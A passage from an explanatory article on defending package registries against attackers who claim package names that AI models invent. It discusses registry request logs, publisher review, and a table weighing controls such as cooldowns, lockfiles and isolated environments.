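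Even with these measures, a registry that receives a request for haystack returns haystack, whether or not the person or agent meant to install a different package. A new package's name also doesn't show whether its publisher got the name from a model. Banning every plausible invented name in advance would block honest developers who chose the same name independently. Aikido kept react-codeshift from attackers by registering it, but someone would have to do the same for thousands of other names.

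Registries, unlike outsiders, have records of requests for packages that don't exist. Frequent requests for the same missing name could help them identify a likely target. An attacker who obtained the records could use them the same way, and Nesbitt has heard people call such logs "toxic waste". The records don't show whether a model invented the name, someone mistyped it, or it belongs to a company's private package.

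Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new publisher's first upload, and anyone with an email address can register. In Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, a maintainer prepares or reviews a package before users receive it. This gives the maintainer a chance to notice malware, but it takes a lot of work and slows every release, and npm could hardly do the same for millions of packages. Even reporting a problem can be difficult. When Churilov tried to report invented npm names, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, so Churilov turned to the company Socket instead.

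### Shared packages and the cost of protection

Only some of these controls reduce the damage when many projects depend on the same package. A registry lookup does not, and an approved list may increase the damage by directing every project to the same few libraries. Cooldowns can help a great deal. If 1,000 projects use one PDF library and 900 of them wait a day before installing a new release, a malicious release discovered within three hours reaches at most 100 projects. If nobody discovers it within the day, the other 900 become exposed together. Different waiting times would spread out the installations and leave more time to react.

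| Control | Effect on damage from a shared package | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | None | The agent's user, through occasional retries |
| Approved list of names | May increase it by narrowing the choice | Staff who review packages, and authors of new ones |
| Lockfile | Delays bad releases, but also fixes | Developers who have to update it |
| Blocked install scripts | Delay the harmful code | Users of packages that need a script |
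| Isolated environment | Reduces what each victim loses | The company that sets it up |
| Malware database | Stops further installations | The researchers who find the malware, and paying customers |
| Cooldown | Reduces the number of victims if discovery is quick | People who install early, and projects waiting for fixes |
| Human approval of releases | Prevents some bad releases | Package maintainers |

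Nesbitt argues that agents tolerate extra friction better than people do. When a check blocks a command, an agent can try again, while a person may lose patience and switch the check off. This tolerance is a good reason to apply strict automatic checks to agents, but it doesn't reduce the work of reviewing packages, maintaining lists or approving releases.

Willison (2026) calls cooldowns "our best defense right now" and says they rest on the hope that somebody else will spot the attack. In the LiteLLM attack, the first report came from a user. If everybody used cooldowns, fewer users would notice a bad release in its first hours, and discovery would depend more on security companies' scanners.
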